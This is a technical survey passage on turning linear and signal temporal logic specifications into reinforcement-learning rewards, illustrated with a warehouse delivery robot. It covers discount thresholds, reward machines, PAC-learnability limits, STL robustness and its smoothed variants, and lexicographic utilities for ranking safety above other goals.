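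If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, however, every ζ works, because only such a policy reaches the target with probability 1. Even then, a learner with limited experience may need a high ζ. In one test, the agent chose between two chains of states. The first was full of accepting transitions but ended in failure, while the second had none but ended in success. At low ζ, Q-learning rated the two choices as equally good after 20,000 episodes, and the resulting mixed policy satisfied the formula half the time. At higher ζ it chose the second chain, but its estimate for the first fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

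A high ζ delays the first reward. At 0.9999, even a perfect patrol makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before the agent receives one. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, address this by giving rewards earlier, and show that the result is equivalent to a discounted reward with a "biased" discount. Under this discount, the agent receives 1 − ζ at each accepting transition and all later rewards are multiplied by ζ, with no discounting anywhere else. After k accepting transitions the total is (1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − ζᵏ, which equals the chance of having reached the target.

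*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same reward but discounts at every step, with two discount factors, because Q-learning without discounting can converge to wrong values. In an accepting state, the agent receives 1 − γ_B and discounts what follows by γ_B. In every other state, it receives nothing and discounts by γ, which has to be much closer to 1. Formally, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) has to go to 0 as γ goes to 1. Non-accepting steps then discount future reward very little compared with accepting ones, and each policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability. As with ζ, there is a threshold beyond which the optimal policies also maximise the satisfaction probability. The proof relies on the smallest difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies.

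The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in grids of 20 cells, where the robot slipped sideways one time in five. In one task, the shortest path to a safe resting place had a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, and the agent learned a longer path with no such risk. In another, whose product MDP had 940 states, it learned to move back and forth between a baby and a charger and to alert an adult when the baby woke up.

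In such small grids, accepting states are never far apart. With the same two discount factors, a patrol that never fails has the following value, counted from an accepting state:

| Steps per round | Value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.911 |
| 1,000 | 0.504 |

All three patrols satisfy the formula with probability 1. A robot that completes a round every 10 steps, but has a 40% chance of never starting, has a value of about 0.59, which is higher than that of the perfectly reliable robot with rounds of 1,000 steps. In a large building, using the settings from the experiments could therefore lead to the wrong policy, and the learning curve would not show the error.

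**How large is large enough?** A bound on the threshold does exist. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, quote one for the discount factor that a learner needs once it has reduced the formula to reaching a target. If the MDP has n states and every transition probability is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are at most M, any discount factor above the following value is enough:

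1 − 1 / ((n!)² · 2²ⁿ⁺³ · M^(2n²))

For 3 states and M = 10, the denominator is 36 × 512 × 10¹⁸, or about 1.8 × 10²², so the bound is about 1 − 5.4 × 10⁻²³. With that discount factor, a reward loses half its value after about 10²² steps, or about 400 million years at a million steps per second. Double-precision arithmetic rounds this bound to exactly 1. For the delivery robot's 700-state product, the bound starts with more than 980,000 nines after the decimal point.

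This is a worst case, and the ledge and corridor needed a discount factor of only 0.9945. But the designer can't tell a mild case from a bad one without knowing the probabilities, and even the bound requires M, which depends on them. In practice, people choose a large discount factor and hope it suffices. The 2023 paper itself leaves it as a setting to tune.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* calls all these schemes "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives, proxies that match the formula only in a limit that their parameters cannot reach. That description is a little harsh, since for any one finite MDP some value short of the limit is enough, though no single value is enough for all finite MDPs.

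### A reward machine that remembers the map

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that reward machines reading full transitions can capture every LTL formula, answering a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. The result covers all ω-regular objectives, which are the sets of infinite runs that some Büchi automaton can recognise. These include everything LTL can express. The reward has no parameter to tune.

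The construction relies on the fact that, with probability one, a run of the product MDP satisfies the formula exactly when it ends up in an accepting end component and stays there. An end component is a set of product states with certain actions allowed in each. Using only those actions, the agent can get from any state in the set to any other but can't leave the set. The component is accepting if visiting all its states infinitely often satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition. One example is the delivery robot's loop through A and B.

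If every step inside such a component earned a reward of 1, a robot could maximise its reward without satisfying the formula. Suppose the component has two states, and the robot must visit the second infinitely often but can stay in the first. It could stay in the first forever and average 1 without ever visiting the second. The construction therefore uses components with exactly one designated action per state. A robot that always takes the designated actions keeps visiting every state in the component.

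The designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, so the machine has to collect this information as the robot moves. Its memory holds the automaton's current state, the set of all product transitions seen so far in the run, and a flag:

- At each step, the machine works out from the recorded transitions which states lie in accepting components with designated actions.
- If the robot is in such a state and the flag is up, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
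- If the robot departs from the designated action by a transition already on record, the flag goes down.
- A transition not yet on record goes into the set and puts the flag back up.

A finite MDP has finitely many transitions, so the discoveries eventually stop. After that, a run's average reward is 1 if it stays in a designated loop and 0 if it has left one. If the loop has a rare exit, the robot eventually takes it, and the machine no longer counts the loop.

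This is consistent with the impossibility result for GF A, which concerns a single machine that reads only labels and has to work in MDPs of any size. Such a machine can base a patrol's reward only on the gaps between visits. The new machine reads full transitions, and the designer builds it for a known set of states and actions. It can therefore detect the loop itself and give a reward of 1 at every step, whether the loop has 10 steps or 10,000.

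The translation also works when learning finds only a near-optimal policy. No policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and the highest achievable values of the two are equal. A policy within 0.01 of the best reward is therefore within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability. For discounted rewards, Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of safety formulas can give a similar guarantee, even if it adds states to the MDP, as long as each step of the new MDP corresponds to at most one step in the original.

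Further from the optimum, reward can still rank policies badly wrong. A robot that alternates between two routes from A to B satisfies the patrol requirement with certainty. But at the junction it departs from the designated action every second round, so the flag goes down for good and its average reward is 0. A robot that sticks to one route but has a 70% chance of breaking down gets a higher average reward, 0.3. The guarantee covers only policies whose reward is close to the best, so a policy with low reward may still be a good one.

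The machine is also enormous. The patrol's product has 300 states, so with four actions and one outcome per action there are 1,200 transitions to remember and up to 2¹²⁰⁰ different records of them. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, a machine no larger than the automaton is enough. A floor plan might supply that knowledge, but it would also have to show every way the robot can slip.

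Existing algorithms for average rewards usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which fails here because a lowered flag or a broken requirement can be permanent. The paper therefore supplies an algorithm of its own. In round k, it runs a standard learner for discounted rewards with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². Two facts make this work:

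- For each finite MDP, discounted and average rewards agree on the best policies once the discount factor is close enough to 1, and eventually the rounds pass that point.
- The failure probabilities add up to about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

From some round on, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. This result settled another open question from Alur and colleagues, whether any algorithm can learn, in the limit, optimal policies for all LTL formulas. Kazemi and colleagues have since continued work on average rewards for ω-regular objectives.

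### No fixed amount of experience is enough

The algorithm does not indicate when it has reached the optimum, and no algorithm can do so in general. The usual standard for learning from finite experience is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance, say 0.01, and a failure probability, say 5%. The algorithm must then have at least a 95% chance of finding a policy within 0.01 of the best, after a number of steps that can be calculated in advance. That number may depend on the size of the MDP and the formula, but not on the transition probabilities.

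Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that for LTL they exist only for "finitary" formulas. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Charge within 200 steps" is finitary, but G ¬hazard, F charge and GF A are not. Alur and colleagues independently proved at about the same time that no such algorithm exists for safety formulas in general.

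An MDP with three states shows why. The robot stands at a junction with two levers. Each pull of one lever opens the way to the charger with probability p, and each pull of the other drops the robot into a pit with the same probability. Otherwise, nothing happens. A robot that always pulls the charger lever satisfies F charge with probability 1, and one that always pulls the pit lever satisfies it with probability 0. After N pulls, the chance of having seen either event is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With a million pulls and p equal to one in a billion, that is about 0.1%. If the robot has seen neither event, it has no evidence about which lever leads to the charger and can only guess. Any N that an algorithm fixes in advance is too small when p is small enough.

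Discounted rewards avoid the problem because events that take a billion steps to happen barely affect them. In the lever example, both levers yield almost no discounted reward, so either choice is within the tolerance. This insensitivity to distant events makes discounted rewards learnable, but it also makes them unfaithful to the formula.

The impossibility holds for every algorithm, however the formula is translated, but it assumes that nothing is known about the transition probabilities. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, then after 688 pulls without an event, the designer can be 99.9% confident that the lever does nothing. Alur and colleagues cite algorithms with PAC guarantees that rely on such a minimum, or on knowing which transitions are possible. They also note that learning from formulas often works well in practice, and suggest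 that realistic environments may have structure that the worst-case examples lack.

### Discounting the formula instead

Another option is to change the specification so that a discounted reward can match it. Using a finite horizon does this, but it makes some formulas equivalent that were previously different. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that, on finite runs, "p holds infinitely often" and "p eventually holds forever" both mean that p holds at the last step.

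Their own proposal keeps endless runs and discounts the temporal operators. A formula then has a value between 0 and 1 on each run instead of being true or false:

- F p has the value λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- G p has the value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never does.
- A conjunction has the smaller of its parts' values, and a negation has 1 minus the value.

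If all operators share a discount factor λ, a reward machine with discounted rewards reproduces these values exactly, and the usual algorithms apply. PAC learning is possible even if the discount factors differ, although the best policy may then need infinite memory.

The translation loses nothing, because the designer already gave up a sharp distinction between violation and delay when writing the formula. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, a robot that enters the hazard zone at step 500 scores 0.993 on G ¬hazard, compared with 1 for a robot that never enters. On F charge, a robot that charges at step 500 scores 0.007, compared with 0 for one that never charges.

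Ordinary and discounted LTL differ most clearly when requirements conflict. Suppose the only charger is inside the hazard zone and the formula is G ¬hazard ∧ F charge. In ordinary LTL, no run can satisfy the formula, so all policies are equally good. In discounted LTL, entering the zone to charge at step n has a value equal to the smaller of 0.99ⁿ and 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This value is highest at n = 69, so the best policy is to wait outside the zone and enter it at step 69.

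## Signal temporal logic robustness as a reward

Discounted LTL scores a run by when events happen, whereas signal temporal logic (STL) can score it by how much room the robot had to spare. A robot that must stay at least half a metre from a hazard zone satisfies the requirement at both 51 cm and 3 m, but its margin is 1 cm in the first case and 2.5 m in the second. STL robustness combines such margins into one signed number for the whole trajectory. Unlike a true-or-false result, this number can show whether a learner is getting closer to satisfying the formula.

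### How to calculate robustness

STL replaces LTL's propositions with predicates, which are inequalities of the form h(x) ≥ 0 on the measurements x. For the half-metre rule, h(x) is the distance to the hazard zone minus 0.5. Temporal operators have time windows, so F[0,200] means "at some point in the next 200 steps". The robustness of a formula follows from these rules:

- Predicate: the value of h(x) at that time.
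- ¬φ: the robustness of φ with its sign reversed.
- φ ∧ ψ: the smaller of the two values.
- φ ∨ ψ: the larger of the two values.
- G[a,b] φ: the smallest value of φ in the window.
- F[a,b] φ: the largest value of φ in the window.

The rule for "until" combines minima and maxima in the same way. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* misprints the rule for conjunction as a maximum, which would count meeting one of two requirements as meeting both.

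Suppose that over three steps the robot's margins from the hazard are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and its margins for being inside the charging bay are −2, −0.5 and 0.1. "Always clear of the hazard" has robustness 0.3 and "eventually in the bay" has robustness 0.1, so their conjunction has robustness 0.1.

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. A robustness of exactly zero does not determine whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) describes the size of the robustness as how far one can perturb the signal before the verdict changes. If the robustness is 0.1, every predicate value can shift by any amount less than 0.1 and the formula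 still holds.

On a single trajectory, robustness therefore distinguishes satisfaction from violation, a distinction that a sum of rewards and penalties can obscure. Robustness loses information when it ranks trajectories that all satisfy or all violate the specification, and when a learner averages it over many trajectories.

### What the minimum hides

Suppose a robot drives for 100 steps, with a hazard margin of −0.2 at one step and a positive margin at the other 99. Its robustness for "always clear of the hazard" is −0.2, the same as for a robot that spends all 100 steps at −0.2. Both runs violate the formula, so the equal scores are faithful to it, but they give an agent that can't yet avoid the hazard entirely no incentive to spend less time there.

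Taking the minimum also leaves some violations unpenalized. Suppose the robot has never come closer than 3 m to its charger, so "eventually charge" scores −3, and its hazard margin is +0.5. The conjunction then scores −3. If the robot drives deep into the hazard zone and its margin falls to −2.9, the conjunction still scores −3. If the detour also brings it 10 cm closer to the charger than before, the score rises to −2.9. During training, the hazard affects the score only when it is the worst-scoring requirement, even if the designer ranked it above everything else.

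Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, present this property as an advantage because it focuses learning on whichever subtask is currently the bottleneck. That is a fair point about learning speed. They also warn that if one requirement's margin changes on a different scale from the others, the agent may optimize only that requirement.

Scale matters because the minimum compares quantities with different units. Suppose policy A has margins of 0.3 m in distance and 0.1 m/s in speed, and policy B has margins of 0.05 m and 0.5 m/s. The minima are 0.1 and 0.05, so A gets the higher reward. If the designer measures distance in centimetres, the margins become (30, 0.1) and (5, 0.5), the minima become 0.1 and 0.5, and B gets the higher reward, even though neither the robot's behaviour nor the truth of the formula has changed.

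Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a robot whose position must exceed 5 on a scale of 0 to 10 and whose battery must exceed 30 on a scale of 0 to 100. At position 6, the robustness is 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100. They recommend rescaling all signals to the same range. This removes the effect of the choice of units, but it treats a tenth of the position range as equivalent to a tenth of the battery range, which the formula does not specify.

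### What the average hides

In a random environment, an agent that uses robustness as its reward maximises expected robustness. Suppose a robot has to reach a loading area within 20 steps, and robustness is the greatest depth it reaches inside the area. It can always reach a shallow alcove, for a robustness of +1. Or it can take a ramp that leads deep into a large bay 40% of the time, for +10, and otherwise leaves it stuck just outside, for −1. The ramp has a mean robustness of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, so the agent takes it and violates the formula 60% of the time. The sign guarantee applies only to individual runs, so a policy with positive mean robustness can still violate the formula in most of them.

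*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) claims to prove that for "eventually" formulas, under three assumptions, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability. The most substantial assumption is that robustness tends to rise as the robot gets closer to the satisfying region and then deeper into it. The alcove and the ramp are compatible with all three assumptions, so the claim is false as stated. The proof varies the satisfaction probability while holding fixed how deep successful runs go into the region, but changing the policy usually changes both.

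Their simulations nevertheless favoured robustness. In one, a robot on a grid had to enter a blue region and a green region every 4 time units over a span of 12. After 1,200 training episodes, the agent that maximised expected robustness satisfied the formula in every test run, and the one that maximised the satisfaction probability never did. Jones and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit. A run that almost alternates between the regions on time gets no reward under the probability objective, so the agent searches at random until it succeeds. Under robustness, the same run scores better than aimless driving, so the agent can improve on it. On an easier task, both agents satisfied the formula every time after 300 episodes.

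This is evidence about learning speed with limited training, because an agent that actually maximised the satisfaction probability would satisfy the formula at least as often as any other. Robustness has a clearer advantage when no policy can satisfy the formula. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of zero, but maximising robustness still produces a policy that comes as close as possible to satisfying the formula, at least on average and in the chosen units.

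### Why the robot needs its history

As in the patrol between A and B, the robot's position alone may not determine its next move. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) explains that in STL the timing matters too. If the robot must reach a region before a deadline, it should head straight there when one step remains but may go elsewhere first when it has plenty of time. If it must enter a region and stay for ten steps, it also needs to know how long it has been inside.

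They solve the problem by making the recent trajectory part of the state. For a formula of the form "always φ" or "eventually φ", the agent remembers as many positions as it needs to evaluate φ. If φ looks two steps ahead, the agent remembers three positions, which gives 676 possible histories in a grid of 16 cells. With ten positions, there would be about 480 million.

The method is therefore practical only for formulas with short inner windows, and it covers only a fragment of STL with limited nesting. Other researchers add compact bookkeeping variables instead of full histories, but according to *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, these approaches also handle only restricted fragments.

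Q-learning needs rewards that it can add up as well, while robustness is a maximum or a minimum over the run. Aksaray and colleagues start from the "log-sum-exp" approximation of the maximum:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

The log-sum-exp approximation of the maximum of n values exceeds the true maximum by at most (log n)/β. The method then drops the logarithm and gives the agent one exponential term as its reward at each step. If r is the robustness of the inner formula at that step, the reward is e^(βr) for "eventually" formulas and −e^(−βr) for "always" formulas.

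They argue that dropping the logarithm leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true for a single trajectory, because a logarithm preserves order, but not for an average over random trajectories. Suppose β is 50, as in their experiments, and one policy is certain to reach r = 1 at a single step, while another reaches r = 1.1 at a single step with a probability of 1% and otherwise fails. The policies' expected rewards are about e⁵⁰ and 0.01 × e⁵⁵ ≈ 1.5 × e⁵⁰, so the agent prefers the policy that fails 99% of the time.

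For "always" formulas the distortion is reversed. A policy certain to violate the formula by 0.1 at one step has an expected reward of about −e⁵ ≈ −148. A policy that satisfies it comfortably 99% of the time and violates it by 0.3 the other 1% has an expected reward of about −0.01 × e¹⁵ ≈ −33,000. The agent therefore chooses the certain violation. The paper's performance bound, which would limit the loss to roughly 0.05 in tasks of the length it tested, doesn't hold in general.

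The learned policies still did well. In the 16-cell grid, where the robot moved as intended 93% of the time, it had to keep visiting regions A and B within every two-step window. After 2,000 training episodes, the robustness-based agent satisfied the formula in 93.6% of 500 test runs, and the agent trained to maximise the satisfaction probability did so in 73.2%. In a simpler task, where the robot had to reach a corner region within seven steps, the rates were 100% and 99.9%. The robustness-based agent tended to continue to the deepest cell of the corner region. This raised its mean robustness from 0.52 to 1.50, although the formula didn't require it.

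### Smoothed and averaged versions

Minima and maxima also make gradient-based optimisation harder. The gradient depends on a single critical step of the trajectory and jumps when another step becomes critical. Researchers have therefore replaced minima and maxima with smoother functions, some of which lose the sign guarantee.

If log-sum-exp replaces the maximum and the minimum, the guarantee fails in both directions. Suppose the robot parks 20 cm short of the charger for 100 steps, so every step has a margin of −0.2. With a sharpness parameter of 10, the smoothed "eventually" gives (log 100 − 2)/10 ≈ +0.26, although the robot never reaches the charger. A robot that stays 10 cm clear of the hazard for 100 steps gets about −0.36 on the smoothed "always", although it satisfies the formula. A larger parameter shrinks these errors. Another remedy, which Mehdipour and colleagues mention, is to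 require the score to exceed the largest possible error instead of zero.

*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) keeps log-sum-exp for the minimum, which it always underestimates. For the maximum, it uses an average weighted heavily toward the largest values. An average can't exceed the true maximum, so the parked robot now scores −0.2, and a positive score always means that the trajectory satisfies the formula. A satisfying trajectory can still get a negative score, as it does for the robot that stays 10 cm clear of the hazard.

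*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a measure "sound" if a positive score guarantees satisfaction and "reverse-sound" if a negative score guarantees violation. One of the measures it analyses has both properties only in the limit as its parameters go to infinity.

The arithmetic-geometric mean of Mehdipour and colleagues keeps both guarantees by checking the signs before it averages. For a conjunction or an "always", it works as follows, with all values scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

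- If every value is positive, add 1 to each, take the geometric mean and subtract 1.
- Otherwise, set the positive values to 0 and take the ordinary mean.

| Version | Positive score guarantees satisfaction | Negative score guarantees violation | Smooth everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | yes | yes | no |
| Log-sum-exp for both | no | no | yes |
| Log-sum-exp minimum, weighted-average maximum | yes | no | yes |
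| Arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | yes | no |

Averaging largely removes the masking. One step at −0.2 among 99 good ones now scores −0.002, while 100 such steps score −0.2. But the agent can still offset a new violation by reducing another. If the hazard margin falls from +0.1 to −0.2 while the charging margin improves from −0.6 to −0.3, the score rises from −0.3 to −0.25, so the agent gains by entering the hazard zone.

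The mean also changes what "eventually" rewards. Mehdipour and colleagues compare three signals that all exceed a threshold by 0.5 at some point in a four-step window. The usual robustness is 0.5 for each. The averaged version gives 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125, depending on how long and how strongly the signal stays above the threshold. They read this as "as early as possible and for as long as possible", although the score for a single "eventually" doesn't depend on how early the signal crosses the threshold. Under the averaged version, a delivery robot that occupies the charger for the whole window scores higher than one that docks once and gets back to work, even though both satisfy F charge equally.

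Longer visits do help when the robot's movements are unreliable. In one test, Mehdipour and colleagues used a known model of the robot to plan a route through two regions, then added random noise to the planned movements. The plan that maximised log-sum-exp robustness failed in 58% of 100 simulations, compared with 41% for the plan that maximised arithmetic-geometric mean robustness. The log-sum-exp plan reached the centre of each region at only one step, so a small disturbance at that step could make it fail.

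None of these versions removes the problem with the ramp and the alcove, because their guarantees apply only to individual trajectories. An agent that maximises the expected score can still choose a policy that often violates the specification but occasionally scores very high.

### Robustness rewards on a robot arm

Li and colleagues extended robustness rewards to robots with continuous movements. They objected to STL's compulsory deadlines because someone who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge would have to decide how long opening the door may take, and a capable robot could fail because the limit is too tight. Their Truncated LTL makes time bounds optional and evaluates formulas over however many steps an episode lasts. This changes what some formulas mean. For example, "eventually stay at the goal forever", which they use in one task, requires only that the arm be at the goal when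 the episode ends.

Li and colleagues tested the reward on a simulated arm with three joints. In one task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In a harder task, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any of them, while avoiding three obstacles. The agent received the robustness once, at the end of each episode. They compared this with a reward that used fixed amounts, such as 5 for the goal and −2 for touching an obstacle, and a reward based on distances, whose coefficients they tuned by a search. The tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness on the easier task but much worse on the harder one, where the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed amounts.

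However, Li and colleagues measured all three agents by robustness, which favours the agent trained on it. They chose this measure because a positive value guarantees that the specification is satisfied, but a plot of average robustness doesn't show how many runs had positive values.

A test on a real robot avoids that problem. A two-armed Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster slot without hitting the table or the toaster, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. After 80 rounds of training with ten attempts each, it succeeded in all 10 trials. With a hand-tuned distance reward, it failed to learn when to open the gripper. Li and colleagues first had to rescale the gripper's margins by hand to match the others. They also removed the toaster during training, so the arm could pass through the toaster's position and lose only some reward. The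 robot could therefore violate the requirement while it learned, which would have been unacceptable with a real hazard.

### Clocks instead of stored trajectories

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, published in August 2026, aims to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula rather than the expected robustness, because expected robustness may favour policies that do very well on a few trajectories but often violate the formula. It also avoids storing the history.

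The method translates the formula into a timed automaton, which has a clock as well as states. Suppose the robot must reach a region and, whenever it later leaves, return within one time unit. Each step outside the region starts a new copy of the automaton with its own clock, which checks whether the robot returns in time. The agent sees a list of the copies' states and running clocks instead of the whole trajectory. The list can still grow without limit, so the method caps it and treats anything that doesn't fit as a failure.

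When the automaton has to check two things at once, it splits its weight equally between them. The reward at each step is proportional to the total weight in accepting states. The theory uses the two-discount-factor scheme that Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues proposed for LTL. Margins matter less than in robustness rewards. Near a threshold, a predicate counts as partly true, as if the measurement were noisy, so the agent earns more by keeping some distance from the boundary.

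The paper proves that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Below 1, a policy with a higher return can be less likely to satisfy the formula, because splitting the weight rewards the robot for the obligations it meets even if it misses others. With sharp thresholds, a robot that leaves the region once and returns one step too late loses half the weight but can collect rewards on the other half forever. A policy that always does this never satisfies the formula, yet it has a higher return (around 0.5 or more) than a policy that satisfies the formula 40% of the time and earns nothing otherwise (about 0.4).

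The experiments covered five simulated environments, including a cart with a pole, several robot arms and a robotic hand. In each, a one-dimensional position had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. In a harder version, each time the position went above 3 or below −3, it also had to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps. The baselines received robustness as their reward at every step. Some also received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, while others used a recurrent network that could learn what to remember.

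On the easier formula, the new method quickly reached 100% satisfaction and beat the baselines in four of the five environments. With the 30-step deadline, the baselines got much worse, while the new method stayed at or near the optimum. A variant with sharp thresholds satisfied the formula about as often but with smaller margins, which suggests that most of the gain in satisfaction doesn't come from the soft thresholds.

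The comparison changes the memory and the reward at the same time, so it doesn't show how much of the baselines' failure is due to robustness itself. The agents also trained with a single discount factor of 0.99 instead of the two that the theory requires. The satisfaction rates are therefore evidence that the method works on these tasks, but the proof doesn't cover the rewards used in training.

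### Formulas as triggers

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL only to decide when a reward machine changes state. Partway through an episode, the method calculates an interval that must contain the final robustness, whatever happens next. If the whole interval is positive, the robot has already satisfied the formula, and if the whole interval is negative, the robot has already violated it. If the interval contains zero, the outcome is still open. This distinguishes a delay from a violation, which a single robustness value for an unfinished trajectory can't do.

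The designer assigns a numerical reward to each transition, and with several machines the total reward is a weighted sum. In a 12×12 grid where the agent had to pick up a key and open a door, agents with the machine had a mean reward of 0.979 over five training runs, compared with 0.197 for the same learning algorithm without it. The baseline's mean and spread are consistent with one success in five runs. On a 7×7 grid, both reached 0.97.

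In a second test, a cart had to balance a pole while driving to region A on the left and then to region B on the right, where it had to stay. The agent earned a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents reached A and stayed on the left, collecting a total reward of about 800, while successful agents collected about 3,000. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore added a formula that defined being stuck as staying on the left for 300 steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200, and they ended the episode whenever the cart met that definition. Agents then learned the full task in all ten training runs.

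The new formula improved learning by treating a delay as a failure. A cart that waits on the left for 300 steps can still reach B before the 500-step episode ends, so it hasn't violated the original task. The designer has in effect added a deadline. This is harmless here because nobody wants the cart to wait, but it would matter if the robot had a good reason to wait.

### Tubes around a trajectory

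*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, September 2026) proposed rewards that need neither robustness scores nor a record of the past. The method starts from a "tube", a region of space that moves and changes size over time. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. The agent observes its state and the current time, and its reward depends on how far inside or outside the tube that state is.

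The tube must be built around one way of satisfying the formula, so staying inside it is sufficient for satisfaction but not necessary. If the formula requires the robot to charge at some point in the next 200 steps, a tube might lead it to the charger at step 120. A robot that charges at step 40 also satisfies the formula, but it leaves the tube and loses reward.

For box-shaped tubes, the reward adds up the margins in each dimension, so a good position in one dimension can offset a violation in another. If the tube extends 1 m to each side of its centre, a robot that is centred from left to right but 0.5 m beyond the front edge receives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, assuming equal weights. The reward is positive here, although Jagabathula and colleagues write that it penalises any position outside the tube. For ball-shaped tubes, they use the radius minus the distance from the centre, which is negative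 everywhere outside. Even then, the agent adds up its rewards over time, so a long time near the centre can outweigh a brief exit into the hazard zone.

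## How a single number erases priorities between requirements

When a reward adds up several quantities, a surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in another. The tube rewards added up margins in different directions, and designers often add up whole requirements in the same way. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, says that designers commonly combine goals such as safety, efficiency and comfort into one sum, with or without weights. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), the reward averages the car's scores on all the traffic rules that apply to the scene and adds a small bonus for the share of rules satisfied. Averaging gives each rule the same importance.

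The delivery robot's designer wants to rank the requirements, with avoiding the hazard zone first, patrolling second and charging third. A single reward can sometimes express this ranking, depending on which policies it has to compare and how much the designer knows about the warehouse.

### Comparing policies one requirement at a time

A lexicographic order ranks policies the way a dictionary orders words. Each policy has a list of satisfaction probabilities, one for each requirement, with the most important first. Of two policies, the better one has the higher probability at the first entry where their lists differ, regardless of later entries. Hahn and colleagues use this order to define the best policy for a ranked list of formulas.

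For the delivery robot, a cautious policy with probabilities (0.99, 0, 0) is therefore better than a busy one with (0.98, 1, 1). Adding the probabilities reverses this order, with totals of 0.99 and 2.98. Giving the first requirement a weight of 300 restores it, with totals of 297 and 296. But a busy policy with probabilities (0.985, 1, 1) then gets 297.5 and ranks above the cautious one, although it is still less safe. A larger weight would correct that pair but would still misrank another pair with a smaller difference in safety.

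### Why an infinitely bad outcome has no single utility

Expected utility theory explains why this keeps happening. It deals with preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a single utility number per outcome can represent someone's preferences, by ranking lotteries according to their expected utility, exactly when the preferences satisfy four axioms:

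- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

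In 1954 Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, expected utility still represents the preferences, but each outcome has a list of numbers instead of a single number. The lists are compared lexicographically, by the first entry where they differ. Preferences that satisfy the other three axioms therefore have either a scalar utility or a lexicographic one.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list has to be. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), which is unrelated to the driving paper, gives a simple condition under which two numbers are enough. Under its "safety first" axiom, one unsafe outcome is so bad that a lottery with any chance of it, however small, is worse than every lottery without it. If entering the hazard zone is such an outcome, a one-in-a-billion chance of entering it outweighs any number of deliveries.

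Giving safety strict priority over deliveries violates continuity. Continuity requires some probability α at which a gamble that yields 100 safe deliveries with probability α, and otherwise entry into the hazard zone, is exactly as good as 10 safe deliveries. If α is below 1, the gamble carries some risk of the hazard, so it is worse than 10 safe deliveries. If α equals 1, the gamble is simply 100 safe deliveries, which is better than 10. No value of α makes the two options equally good.

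Under this axiom and the usual four axioms for safe outcomes, a safe outcome has utility (0, u) and the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). The expected value of the first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the second number matters only when two policies are equally safe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses the same kind of two-layer utility for the problem of getting an AI system to accept being shut down.

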